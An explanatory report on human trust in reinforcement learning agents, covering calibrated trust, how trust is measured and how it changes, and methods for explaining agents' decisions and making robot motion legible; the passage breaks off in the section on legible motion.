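# Human trust in reinforcement learning agents: explanation, learned preferences and influence on people

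## What does it mean to trust a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. Engineers supply the reward and leave the agent to find out what raises it. They have used RL to train game-playing programs, robots, recommender systems and large language models. The method can produce very capable behaviour, but nobody writes down the reasons for that behaviour, and often nobody knows them. People who work with such an agent or take its advice must often decide how far to trust it without knowing why it acts as it does.

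### A small example

Suppose a robot carries parcels from the front door of an office building to a desk. The short route through the hall takes three steps, but the second step crosses a wet patch where the robot falls one time in five. The long route through a dry corridor takes six steps. The designers subtract 1 point for every step, add 10 for a delivery and subtract 20 for a fall, which ends the trip.

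The robot's position is its state and each move is an action. The rule that hands out the points is the reward function, and the sum of the points over a trip is the return. Add the probabilities with which actions lead to new states (here, the one-in-five chance of a fall) and the result is a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of an RL problem. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, write the agent's goal as finding a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that maximises the expected value of

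Σ γ^t r_t

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ set to 1, the long route returns 10 − 6 = 4. The short route returns 10 − 3 = 7 four times in five and −2 − 20 = −22 the fifth time, an average of 1.2. After enough trips the robot settles on the long way round.

In the simplest case, all that training leaves behind is a table of numbers: at the door, 1.2 for the hall and 4.0 for the corridor. Nothing in the table mentions water. In most modern agents a large neural network takes the place of the table, and even those two numbers are hard to find. A visitor who watches the robot make its detour cannot tell whether it is steering clear of a real hazard or repeating a habit from a training building whose hall happened to be wet. The behaviour looks the same either way. (If the robot cannot sense whether the floor is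 wet, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent has to act on a guess about the part of the state that it cannot see.)

Xu and colleagues mostly discuss engineering in their survey, such as how to build agents that withstand disturbances, respect safety limits and cope with new situations. Near the end, they name the open problem of how to enhance human trust in RL agents by enabling them to behave explainably, to understand human preferences "and even affect human's behaviors". They also list respect for privacy and fairness in teamwork, which have large separate literatures and are outside the scope of this report.

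Of the three remaining proposals, explanation gives people better information about the agent, learning their preferences changes the agent, and influence changes the people themselves. It is much less obvious why influence should make trust better founded.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve the person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Most later work on robots and AI has adopted this definition. Following the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, they hold that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A pilot may believe that an autopilot holds altitude well, feel confident in it and intend to switch it on, but not do so because an emergency leaves no time. The pilot's confidence is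 trust, while reliance is the pilot's behaviour in letting the system act or keeping hold of the controls.

Trustworthiness, the third concept, is how fit an agent is for people to rely on, regardless of what they think of it. It is easily confused with trust. Xu and colleagues use Lee and See's definition of trust to define "trustworthiness", although the rest of their survey uses that word for properties of the agent. The distinction matters because an agent can become more trusted without becoming more trustworthy, and vice versa.

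Reliance on automation can go wrong in two ways, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named misuse (overreliance) and disuse (neglect). Lee and See open their review with cases of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

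Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse of automation to false alarms, which are common when designers overlook how rarely the condition they want to detect occurs. Suppose a fault occurs in one check out of 1,000, and a detector catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of healthy checks. In 1,000 checks it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the detector is responding sensibly to experience, but will also ignore the alarm that is real.

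Calibrated trust matches what the agent can do. People tend to rely on an agent too much when their trust exceeds its abilities, and too little when their trust falls short of them. Lee and See also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability, so it is low in somebody who trusts a poor system almost as much as an excellent one. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments. A person whose trust is specific can rely on the parcel robot in dry weather and watch it closely when it rains.

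"Enhancing trust" seems to be a good goal only when people trust an agent less than it deserves. When they already trust it too much, more trust makes accidents more likely. Lee and See begin their design advice with "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." This matters in practice because trust is fairly easy to raise without making a system any better at its job. In studies they review, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and cool colours and a balanced layout did the same for an interface. Lee and See also suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice, if people can understand it well enough to rely on it correctly.

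No single number shows how much trust current agents deserve. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two sets of tasks, one of web research and file handling and the other of simulated customer service. They ran each task five times and measured, among other things, how consistent an agent's results were. If an agent succeeds on a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, since a user can at least plan around it. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Accuracy rose far more than overall reliability over the 24 months. The agents' stated confidence became noticeably closer to their average success rate, but consistency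 improved little, and on the web research tasks the newer models were no better at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures. These results come from only two sets of tasks, but the distinction between accuracy and reliability applies in other settings too. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable working alone.

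A track record is only one reason people trust a system. Lee and See distinguish performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended). The makers of an ordinary autopilot can address all three by publishing its failure rate, describing its control rules and stating what it is for.

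An RL agent offers weaker grounds for trust in its process and purpose. Its process is a learned policy that nobody designed line by line, so people have to reconstruct an explanation afterwards, and experiments have to test whether such explanations improve reliance. Its purpose is whatever the reward function scores, which may differ from what the designers intended. This leaves performance as the main basis for trust, and trust with only one basis tends to be fragile. Lee and See cite research on human relationships in which trust based on understanding the other party's motives held up better than trust based on reliable behaviour alone.

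### Measuring trust

Because trust is an attitude, researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) list several standard questionnaires, including a checklist by Jian and colleagues and a set of items by Muir and Moray, whose work on trust in automation dates from the 1980s and 1990s. Naderi and colleagues used a 14-item scale on which people estimate how much of the time a robot is reliable, predictable, friendly, able to meet the needs of the task, and so on. Questionnaires are easy to administer, and researchers have validated them extensively, but they interrupt the work, and most studies give them only once, at the end. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call this a "snapshot" view, since two people can give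 the same rating at the end of a session even if one has been gaining confidence and the other losing it.

Researchers can instead watch what people do, recording whether a person hands a task to the robot, how long they hesitate, and how often they intervene or take back control. Some also record heart rate, eye movements or brain activity, though the link between such signals and trust is hard to interpret.

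Trust ratings and behaviour often disagree because other factors also affect the steps from beliefs to attitudes, intentions and actions. The best-documented factor is self-confidence. People choose between using the automation and doing the task themselves, so a person who moderately trusts a system will use it if they doubt their own skill and leave it off if they do not. In one study in Lee and See's review, errors by a vehicle navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. In another, people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated system, even though the system was modelled on their performance and did exactly as well.

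Workload also affects how often people intervene. People monitoring reliable automation miss many of its failures when they have other tasks to do, but catch almost all of them when monitoring is their only job. Counting interventions would suggest two very different levels of trust, though the main difference may be how busy people were. General attitudes toward automation can also mislead. In a 1993 experiment, people whose questionnaire answers marked them as complacent about automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, while the others detected 18.7%. A low rate of intervention may therefore reflect trust, distraction or a lack of confidence in one's own driving, and a study that reports only one kind of measure does not establish which.

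### How trust moves with experience

People revise their trust as they watch an agent succeed and fail. In the three experiments described below, the experimenters fixed the agent's performance in advance and did not use a trained RL policy. The findings are therefore about how people learn from a track record, regardless of what produced it.

Guo and Yang start from three regularities in earlier studies: trust now depends on trust a moment ago, failures usually move it more than successes do, and it settles down with repeated use. Their model captures all three with two running counts. At any moment a person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, follows a Beta distribution, a bell or slope confined to that interval whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The predicted trust is its mean:

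trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight w^s to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight w^f to β. The starting values of α and β represent the person's initial attitude. For example, a person might start with α = 3 and β = 2 and count a failure twice as much as a success (w^s = 1, w^f = 2). Three successes and then one failure give the following.

| Event | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
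| Start | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Success | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Success | 5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Success | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Failure | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |

One failure has cancelled three successes. If the failure had come after thirty successes, trust would have fallen only from 0.94 to 0.89, because the counts would already have been large.

In the long run, for an agent that succeeds with probability r, the model predicts that trust settles at

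r·w^s / (r·w^s + (1 − r)·w^f)

If r is 0.8, the trust of the person in the example settles at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.67. Only someone who weighs successes and failures equally reaches 0.8. So if trust is meant to estimate the success rate, most people under this model never become calibrated, however long they watch. Some extra caution is reasonable when a failure does more harm than a success does good, so the gap is not necessarily a mistake. Researchers therefore need to state what trust should match before they can measure calibration.

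Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission with four drones. The drones detected threats with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90%, and participants rated their trust after every trial. Given a new person's first ten ratings and one in every ten after that, the model predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models given the same information. For most participants, failures affected trust more than successes did. Some people did not fit: "oscillators", whose trust fluctuated, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed very low whatever the drones did. A model like this lets a robot estimate trust without constantly asking people to rate it, and a planner can treat trust as a hidden part of the state, as the trust-POMDP does.

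Two of the model's simplifications matter for learning agents. First, it predicts trust only from the numbers of successes and failures, so their order has no effect on the final value. If the failure comes first in the example, trust drops to 0.43, then climbs back to exactly 0.60. Order seems to matter to real people, since Lee and See report that an unreliable start leaves trust and reliance lower even after the system improves. Second, as Guo and Yang point out, the model assumes that the agent's ability is constant. An RL agent may go on learning, or its makers may replace it overnight with a retrained version. A user who has seen a long record of successes will be slow to notice that the record comes from a different policy.

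Many AI systems also report how confident they are, which can help people decide whether to trust a particular answer, provided that the stated confidence reflects how likely the answer is to be correct. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for misleading confidence scores. The 200 participants watched a one-second animation of moving dots, read an AI's answer about which colour had more dots, along with its stated confidence, and judged whether the answer was correct. There were equal numbers of dots in each colour, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time. Its confidence was sensible for one group, too high for another and too low for a third. For the fourth group it was reversed, with low confidence on correct answers and high confidence on wrong ones.

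People learned a good deal over 50 trials with immediate feedback. Between the first ten trials and the last ten, accuracy rose from 62% to 86% with sensible confidence, from 55% to 87% with overconfidence and from 62% to 88% with underconfidence. With the reversed signal it rose from 42% to 69% on average, but 44% of this group never got reliably above chance, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. Li and Steyvers set the threshold for this at 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials.

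Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a formula that turns the AI's stated confidence c into the accuracy v that a person perceives:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to the confidence score. After each trial, both change in proportion to the prediction error, which is the gap between what the person expected and what happened. A basic RL algorithm updates its estimates in the same way. The average fitted values for the overconfident AI imply that people treated a stated 60% as about 70% at the start and as roughly one chance in three by the end. The people who failed with the reversed signal began with much the same expectations as those who succeeded, but hardly changed w when they were wrong. People seem to discount an overconfident adviser fairly quickly, but to find it much harder to accept that confidence is a bad sign. Prompt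 feedback also made learning easier in the experiment than it often is outside the laboratory, where feedback often comes late or never. However, people outside the laboratory can often check an answer for themselves, which these participants could not.

People's trust in an agent also has to last through its errors. Naderi and colleagues had 30 university students work with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work, fetching foam blocks and counting bricks in a store. In each task the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face, then failed, then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. In the fetching task, average trust on a 100-point scale was 65.3 before the students had seen the robot work, 76.5 after the success, 57.0 after the failure and 65.6 after the apology, so trust recovered 44% of the loss. In the counting task it recovered 38%.

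Every participant received the apology, so the study cannot separate its effect from the effect of a little time passing or being asked again. In the fetching task, ratings of how friendly and communicative the robot was recovered strongly, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. This makes sense, because an apology is no evidence that the robot will bring the right block next time. Among the five participants with the most negative prior view of robots, trust fell further after the apology in the first task, and several of them said that on a building site they would prefer immediate action to regret.

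The students also said whether they would give the robot another chance at a similar task. The share who agreed fell from 90% after the first failure and apology to 63% after the second, while the average trust rating fell only from 65.2 to 61.0.

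## How can a trained agent's decisions be explained?

A program that approves loans makes one decision at a time, so an explanation can point to the entries in an application that most affected the result. An RL agent chooses an action largely for what happens later, most of which is not in its present input. The parcel robot turns into the dry corridor to avoid a possible fall two steps down the hall. Highlighting the wet patch in a camera image would be relevant, but it would leave out the fall, its probability and the three extra steps the robot takes to avoid it.

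Many explanation methods therefore start from the agent's Q-values. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The 1.2 and 4.0 in the parcel robot's table are Q-values, and they show which route the robot prefers but not why.

Most of the methods below are post hoc, meaning that researchers apply them after training to a policy that nobody can read directly. A post hoc explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the behaviour, but it can be clear and plausible and still be wrong. An unfaithful explanation may increase people's trust in the agent without giving them better reasons to trust it.

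*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers 238 papers published up to 2024 and sorts methods by what they explain. It counts 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences of actions. These counts overlap and include some works whose main aim was not explanation. Sequences get little attention, which is odd for a field about sequential decisions. Saulières attributes this to the influence of older methods for classifiers, which explain either one output or the whole model.

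### What did the agent look at?

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the agent's input, with the strongest colours on the parts that most affect its output. Some researchers compute it from the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Others build an attention module into the network and display the attention weights. Perturbation is the easiest approach to understand and needs no access to the network's internals. The researcher blurs or removes one feature of the state, feeds the altered state to the agent, records how much the output changes, and repeats this for every feature.

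When a method removes pieces from a chess position to explain a move, which pieces it marks as important depends a good deal on which change it records. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) discusses a position in which White's bishop moves to b6 and traps a rook and a queen. The move works because a white knight protects the bishop. White's own queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes every white move worse, so a method that records the drop in the chosen move's Q-value marks the queen as important. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different white move more attractive, so a method that records any change in the policy marks the pawn.

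Their own method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), tries to keep only the features that matter to the chosen action â. It first turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

If s′ is the altered state, the drop in the chosen action's share is Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). Removing White's queen lowers all the Q-values by a similar amount, so the share barely moves. SARFA then leaves out the chosen action and compares the shares of the remaining actions before and after the change. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 for two identical distributions and grows as they move apart. With K = 1 / (1 + D), the saliency of the feature is

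S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either is low. Invented Q-values for three possible moves show the effect.

| Piece removed | Q-values (chosen move first) | Drop in chosen move's Q-value | SARFA saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1, 1 | – | – |
| White queen | 1, −1, −1 | 2 | 0 |
| White knight | 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.77 |
| Black pawn | 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.21 |

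The queen no longer appears on the saliency map, and the knight has most of the saliency. The pawn keeps a little because a stronger alternative move reduces the chosen move's share.

To test the maps, Puri and colleagues had three expert players mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA's maps matched the experts' markings better than those of two earlier methods. This is good evidence that the maps make sense to chess players, but poor evidence of faithfulness, because the experts marked what mattered in the position, which may differ from what the program relied on. If a program found the right move for a strange reason, a faithful map would score badly.

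When an agent's input is a list of measurements, as with a traffic-light controller, researchers often use SHAP instead. It estimates each measurement's contribution to a decision by averaging the effect of adding it to different combinations of the others. Like a saliency map, SHAP shows which inputs mattered but not the consequences the agent was aiming for.

People tend to supply the missing part of the explanation themselves. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, not just describe what it was focusing on, but only three came with any further experiment. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver in a game but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is hard to think of an observation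 that would refute this.

They propose turning each explanation into a prediction and testing it by changing the game. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and a popular explanation of how trained agents play is that they learn to aim the ball through a tunnel in the bricks. Saliency maps are bright around the tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright region should follow the tunnel when experimenters shift the wall sideways. But the saliency weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right, and moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

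Two further tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The first examined enemies, which seemed to light up on the saliency map as they neared the player, suggesting that the agent was watching for nearby threats. Over 1,000 frames, however, saliency had little or no consistent relation to distance, and moving the enemies nearer or farther away had almost no effect. The second examined the displayed score, which was often as bright on the map as the player's figure. When Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers, the agent played worse, to varying degrees, but the score's saliency hardly changed. The score therefore did affect the agent's play, but the map didn't show how the agent used it.

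These experiments cover only two games and one training method. A prediction can fail because the agent lacks the concept or because the map is bad at detecting it. Blurring and masking also produce images that the agent never saw in training, so its response to them may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which other experiments have to test.

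### What does it expect to gain?

Designers often build a reward from several parts, but the agent usually receives only the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the parts separate. Their agent learns one Q-value for each component c of the reward, and these add up to the usual one:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The parcel robot's reward has three components. In the hall, the robot delivers the parcel four times in five (0.8 × 10 = 8), falls one time in five (0.2 × −20 = −4) and takes 2.8 steps on average.

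| Component | Corridor | Hall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| Falls | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Steps | −6 | −2.8 | −3.2 |
| Total | 4 | 1.2 | +2.8 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last column a reward difference explanation. Some rewards have many more components (the reward for an agent that played the video game Dota 2 had over ten), so they also define a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation. It lists the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, along with the main disadvantages that make those advantages necessary. Here the disadvantages total 3.2 and the +4 for falls is enough to outweigh them, so the explanation reduces to "more steps, but no falls".

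A visitor who wondered whether the detour was just a habit now knows that the robot predicts falls in the hall. But the −4 is a prediction from training, and an explanation can accurately describe an agent's reasons even when the agent's predictions are wrong. If the training building had a wet hall and this one is dry, the table would look the same.

Whether the components are faithful depends on how the agent learns them. After each step, the learning rule moves Q_c towards the reward just received plus the component's value in the next state, which has to be calculated for a particular next action. An earlier method, HRA, uses the action that is best for each component alone. When Juozapaitis and colleagues tried HRA in a small grid world containing cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, the agent stopped directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. The separate Q-values showed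 that the gold component was calculated as if the agent would go on to fetch the gold, and the treasure component as if it would fetch the treasure. Reaching the treasure ended the game, so every move that put it off was valued as if the agent would still get both.

Their own rule assumes that the agent will next take the action with the highest total value across components. They prove that, when the agent stores its values in a table, each component converges to its true value under the best policy. The grid world was small enough to calculate the true values exactly. Their agent's components came very close to these values, while HRA's were far off. An exact comparison is impractical in large environments, but researchers can run the agent many times from one state and compare the average reward from each component with the prediction.

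*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) produces explanations with Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), which estimates the value of each part of the reward separately. It first checks in a driving environment that HRA learns about as well as an agent with a single reward. Good performance does not establish that the separate estimates are accurate, and it is easy to skip checking them.

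Reward decomposition has been most convincing as a tool for developers. In a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that their successful agents hardly responded to the reward for landing safely or the penalty for crashing. They relied almost entirely on shaping rewards, the extra points that designers add to speed up learning, here for low speed and closeness to the landing pad. The researchers also noticed that HRA was predicting large gains from components that could only be penalties, and traced the error to the optimiser. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extend the approach to actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy alongside the value estimates. The method requires a reward with meaningful parts, so it doesn't work for a chess program whose only reward is one point for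 a win.

Splitting the reward by time avoids this requirement. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ at 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The discounted rewards the drone expects at each step are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26 for up, and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for down. Both routes are worth 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner.

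To produce such a list, the network outputs the expected reward for each of the next N steps and one number for all the reward after that. Training makes these predictions consistent with one another. For example, apart from the discount, the reward the agent predicts three steps ahead should match the reward it predicts two steps ahead after taking the next step.

Towers and colleagues applied this to Atari games, predicting rewards over 40 steps. In Breakout, the agent expected a reward about every 15 steps, which fits the time the ball takes to reach the bricks and return. In one moment of the submarine game Seaquest, firing immediately brought a reward slightly sooner than waiting did, but made no lasting difference. They drew a separate saliency map for each predicted reward. The ball mattered most for a reward one step away, while the bricks mattered more for a reward 40 steps away.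 Such maps restore some of the missing information about timing, though Atrey and colleagues' objections still apply to the interpretations people base on them.

The predictions are easy to check against the rewards that later arrive, but an existing agent does not make such predictions. Towers and colleagues therefore trained new agents, using the originals as teachers. The new agents' Q-values were close to the originals' but not identical, and in three games the new agents scored slightly higher, for example 399 against 387 in Breakout. The explanations therefore describe an agent similar to the original, rather than the original itself. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits expected reward by step and component at once. For the parcel robot, this would place the −4 for falls at the second step of the hall route.

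### What does it generally do?

Before handing a task to an agent, people need some idea of how it behaves across many situations. They could simply watch it work, but most of what they saw would be routine. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, present an algorithm that selects short clips of the moments that matter. It scores the importance of a state by the gap between the best and the worst action:

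I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

A self-driving car's choice between two streets with the same arrival time scores close to zero, while choosing whether to leave a motorway scores much higher. The parcel robot's choice at the front door scores 4.0 − 1.2 = 2.8.

Amir and Amir used the algorithm on agents that played Ms. Pac-Man. It ran 50 simulated games and kept the five states it scored as most important, replacing the lowest whenever a new state scored higher. Each state was shown in a clip of 40 steps so that viewers could see what came before and after. The most important moments in a game can be very similar, so a variant compares each new state with the most similar one already chosen and keeps whichever is more important. HIGHLIGHTS is still a standard point of comparison, for example in *From Actions to Words* (2025), which generates text summaries.

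The clips show real behaviour, so they cannot be unfaithful in the way that an interpretation of a saliency map can, but the choice of clips can still mislead. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability may have similar summaries if they act alike in the most important states. It proposes showing people the situations in which the agents disagree. The importance score also depends on how many actions are available and on the agent's own Q-values. If an agent has never learned that a situation is dangerous, its Q-values there will differ little, and the summary will probably leave out the kind of failure that a cautious user would most want to see.

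One way to check a summary is to see how well people can predict the agent's actions in new situations after watching the summary. *Toward robust policy summarization* (Lage, Doshi-Velez and colleagues) describes earlier work that uses this idea to build summaries, by selecting the examples from which a learner could best reconstruct the policy. This approach assumes that viewers infer the agent's reward from its behaviour. If real viewers reason differently, they may learn little from a summary that scores well.

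Distillation trains a simpler model, which people can read, to imitate the network. The model is most often a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. Saulières found 17 works of this kind. A well-known example is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018. It records the network's actions during play and fits a tree to them. It then lets the tree play, adds to the data what the network would have done in the states the tree reached, and fits a new tree. This second stage matters because a small mistake can take the tree into states that the network would never have visited. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm, so that a small tree gets the important decisions right.

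A decision tree for the parcel robot might first test whether the robot is at the front door and then whether the hall floor is wet. If the tree has no test for water, the detour does not depend on water, at least in the states used to fit the tree. This nearly answers the visitor's question. But if the hall was wet in every training run, trees with and without the water test would fit the data equally well.

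Researchers usually check how often the tree and the network choose the same action. Even 99% agreement means about two different choices in a run of 200 steps, and those two may be the ones that matter. A tree that tests individual pixels is also too hard for a person to read, so some researchers first convert the image into a list of objects and their positions. Others fit graphs, programs or equations instead of trees. Topin and Veloso group similar states into the nodes of a graph, then label each node with the agent's action and each link between nodes with its probability.

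Engineers can ensure that a decision tree explains an agent faithfully by using the tree itself as the policy. Saulières lists 54 works that train a readable policy from the start, as rules, trees, equations, programs or a hierarchy of simpler policies. This is the safest option where it performs well enough. But the policy has to stay small and use features that people understand, which is easier for balancing a pole than for playing a game from raw images.

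### Why this and not that?

People often ask why an agent did one thing when they expected another. A counterfactual explanation shows what would have been different if something had changed.

Some methods change the state, looking for a situation close to the present one in which the agent would have acted as the person expected. For the parcel robot, this might be the same entrance with a dry floor. Saulières describes a method by Olson and colleagues for Atari games, in which one network removes the information in an image that relates to the choice of action, and another redraws the image to suit a different choice. The results are not always convincing. In one Ms. Pac-Man example, the image meant to show when the agent would turn left was missing the player's character. A later method by Huber and colleagues did better, placing the character safely in the left part of the maze.

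Anyone can check part of a counterfactual explanation by giving the agent the altered state and seeing what it does. It is harder to establish that the state could occur and that the change shown is what made the agent act differently. Gajcin and Dusparic address the first problem by searching for counterfactual states that the agent could reach from its current state, and they return the actions that lead there.

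Other methods show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A person proposes an alternative action, a simulator carries it out, and the agent's policy chooses the actions that follow. The person can then compare the original and alternative sequences by their rewards or actions. In a system by Alabdulkarim and Riedl, additional models that learn alongside the agent estimate how much each type of reward influences each sequence. These comparisons include future consequences, as an explanation of an RL agent's choice should, but their accuracy depends on the simulator. They also show what would have followed from the alternative, which may be quite different from what the agent expected if its Q-values were inaccurate.

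Causal explanations make the links between actions and outcomes explicit. Madumal and colleagues drew a causal graph by hand for an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Its arrows show which features of the game affect which others, and which action causes each effect. Following the arrows from an action to a reward gives an explanation such as "building this makes that possible, which leads to a win". Yu and colleagues instead learned the graph from the agent's interactions with its environment, so designers don't have to draw it. Experimenters can test each arrow by changing one feature and checking whether the feature it points to changes, but this only tests whether the graph describes the environment correctly. The graph may be correct even if the agent chose its action for some other reason. To test whether the explanation is faithful to the agent's decision, experimenters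 also have to change the supposed reason and see whether the agent's choice changes.

### What happened in similar cases?

Another kind of explanation traces an agent's behaviour to the training experience that produced it. The simplest version would search the stored training episodes for states that resemble the present one and play the closest clips. The parcel robot's visitor might see a video of the robot slipping in another building's hall. The video would show that the robot learned its caution in a different place, which the reward table could not show.

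Researchers have explored this approach much less than the others. Saulières describes a few works by Dao, Mishra and colleagues that identify the states with the greatest effect on the agent's learning. A memory-based method by Cruz and colleagues records how likely the agent is to reach its goal from each state and how many steps this takes, so the agent can justify an action by its chance of success. Counting successes in new runs is enough to check those figures.

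Clips of training episodes are harder to check, because an episode may resemble the present case without having affected the policy, and episodes that look quite different may have shaped it. The direct test is to remove the chosen episodes, retrain the agent and see whether it still acts the same way. This takes a lot of computation for a large agent, and two training runs can differ by chance even on identical data, so researchers would need to repeat each version several times. Without such a test, a video of a similar episode illustrates the agent's behaviour but may have nothing to do with its cause.

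### Comparing the methods

There is little direct evidence to help a developer choose between these methods. Of the 238 papers in Saulières's survey, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method for RL, and 55 ran a user study. The field has no common measure of explanation quality, and one would be hard to devise because a decision tree and a set of video clips are used to answer different questions.

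Comparisons are easier among methods of one type. Xiong and colleagues built benchmark tests for methods that rank the importance of input features, covering fidelity to the agent, stability and computing time. In a test by Wäldchen and colleagues, a Connect Four player sees only the squares that an explanation method marked as important, and the method does well if the player still wins. This shows whether the marked squares contain enough information to play well, but not whether the original agent used them, because a different set of squares might have worked just as well.

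## Can an agent act so that people can see what it is trying to do?

A person working beside a robot usually needs to know what it is about to do while it is still moving, which leaves no time to study a saliency map or a table of Q-values. Designers can instead make the robot move so that people can tell what it is trying to do without a separate explanation. To do this, they have to make assumptions about how people interpret movement.

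### Predictable and legible motion

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, build on a distinction they drew with Kenton Lee in 2013 between predictable and legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. For example, people expect a diary to be in its owner's everyday scrawl, so the scrawl is predictable, but it can be hard to read.

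A straight reach toward the only cup on a table is both predictable and legible. If there is a second cup close to the first, a straight reach is still predictable, but it isn't legible at first because it could be heading for either cup.

To calculate how legible a movement is, Dragan and Srinivasa model the observer. They assume that people expect efficient movement and judge each possible goal by how wasteful the path so far would be as a way of reaching it. The extra cost for a goal G is the cost of the path so far, plus the cheapest way of finishing from here, minus the cheapest way of reaching G from the start. Then

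P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−extra cost for G)

where P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved, and the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

Suppose a robot hand starts 41 cm from each of two cups, which stand 18 cm apart, and is reaching for the one on the right. The robot loses 1 point for every 2 cm the hand moves. The straight path is 41 cm long. A bent path runs 15 cm diagonally until the hand is directly in front of the right-hand cup, then 28 cm straight ahead, for a total of 43 cm. An observer who thinks the hand is equally likely to be reaching for either cup sees the first 15 cm of one path or the other.

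| Path seen so far | Detour if the goal is the right cup | Detour if the goal is the left cup | Probability of the right cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 cm | 2.2 cm | 75% |
| Bent | 2 cm | 7.3 cm | 93% |

The bent path is a slightly poor route to the right cup but a much worse route to the left one. On the straight path, the observer would be 93% sure only after the hand had travelled 25 cm. An extra 2 cm of movement therefore lets the observer reach that confidence 10 cm sooner.

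The legibility of a whole path is a weighted average of the probability of the true goal G* along the way:

legibility = Σ_t f(t) · P(G* | path up to t) / Σ_t f(t)

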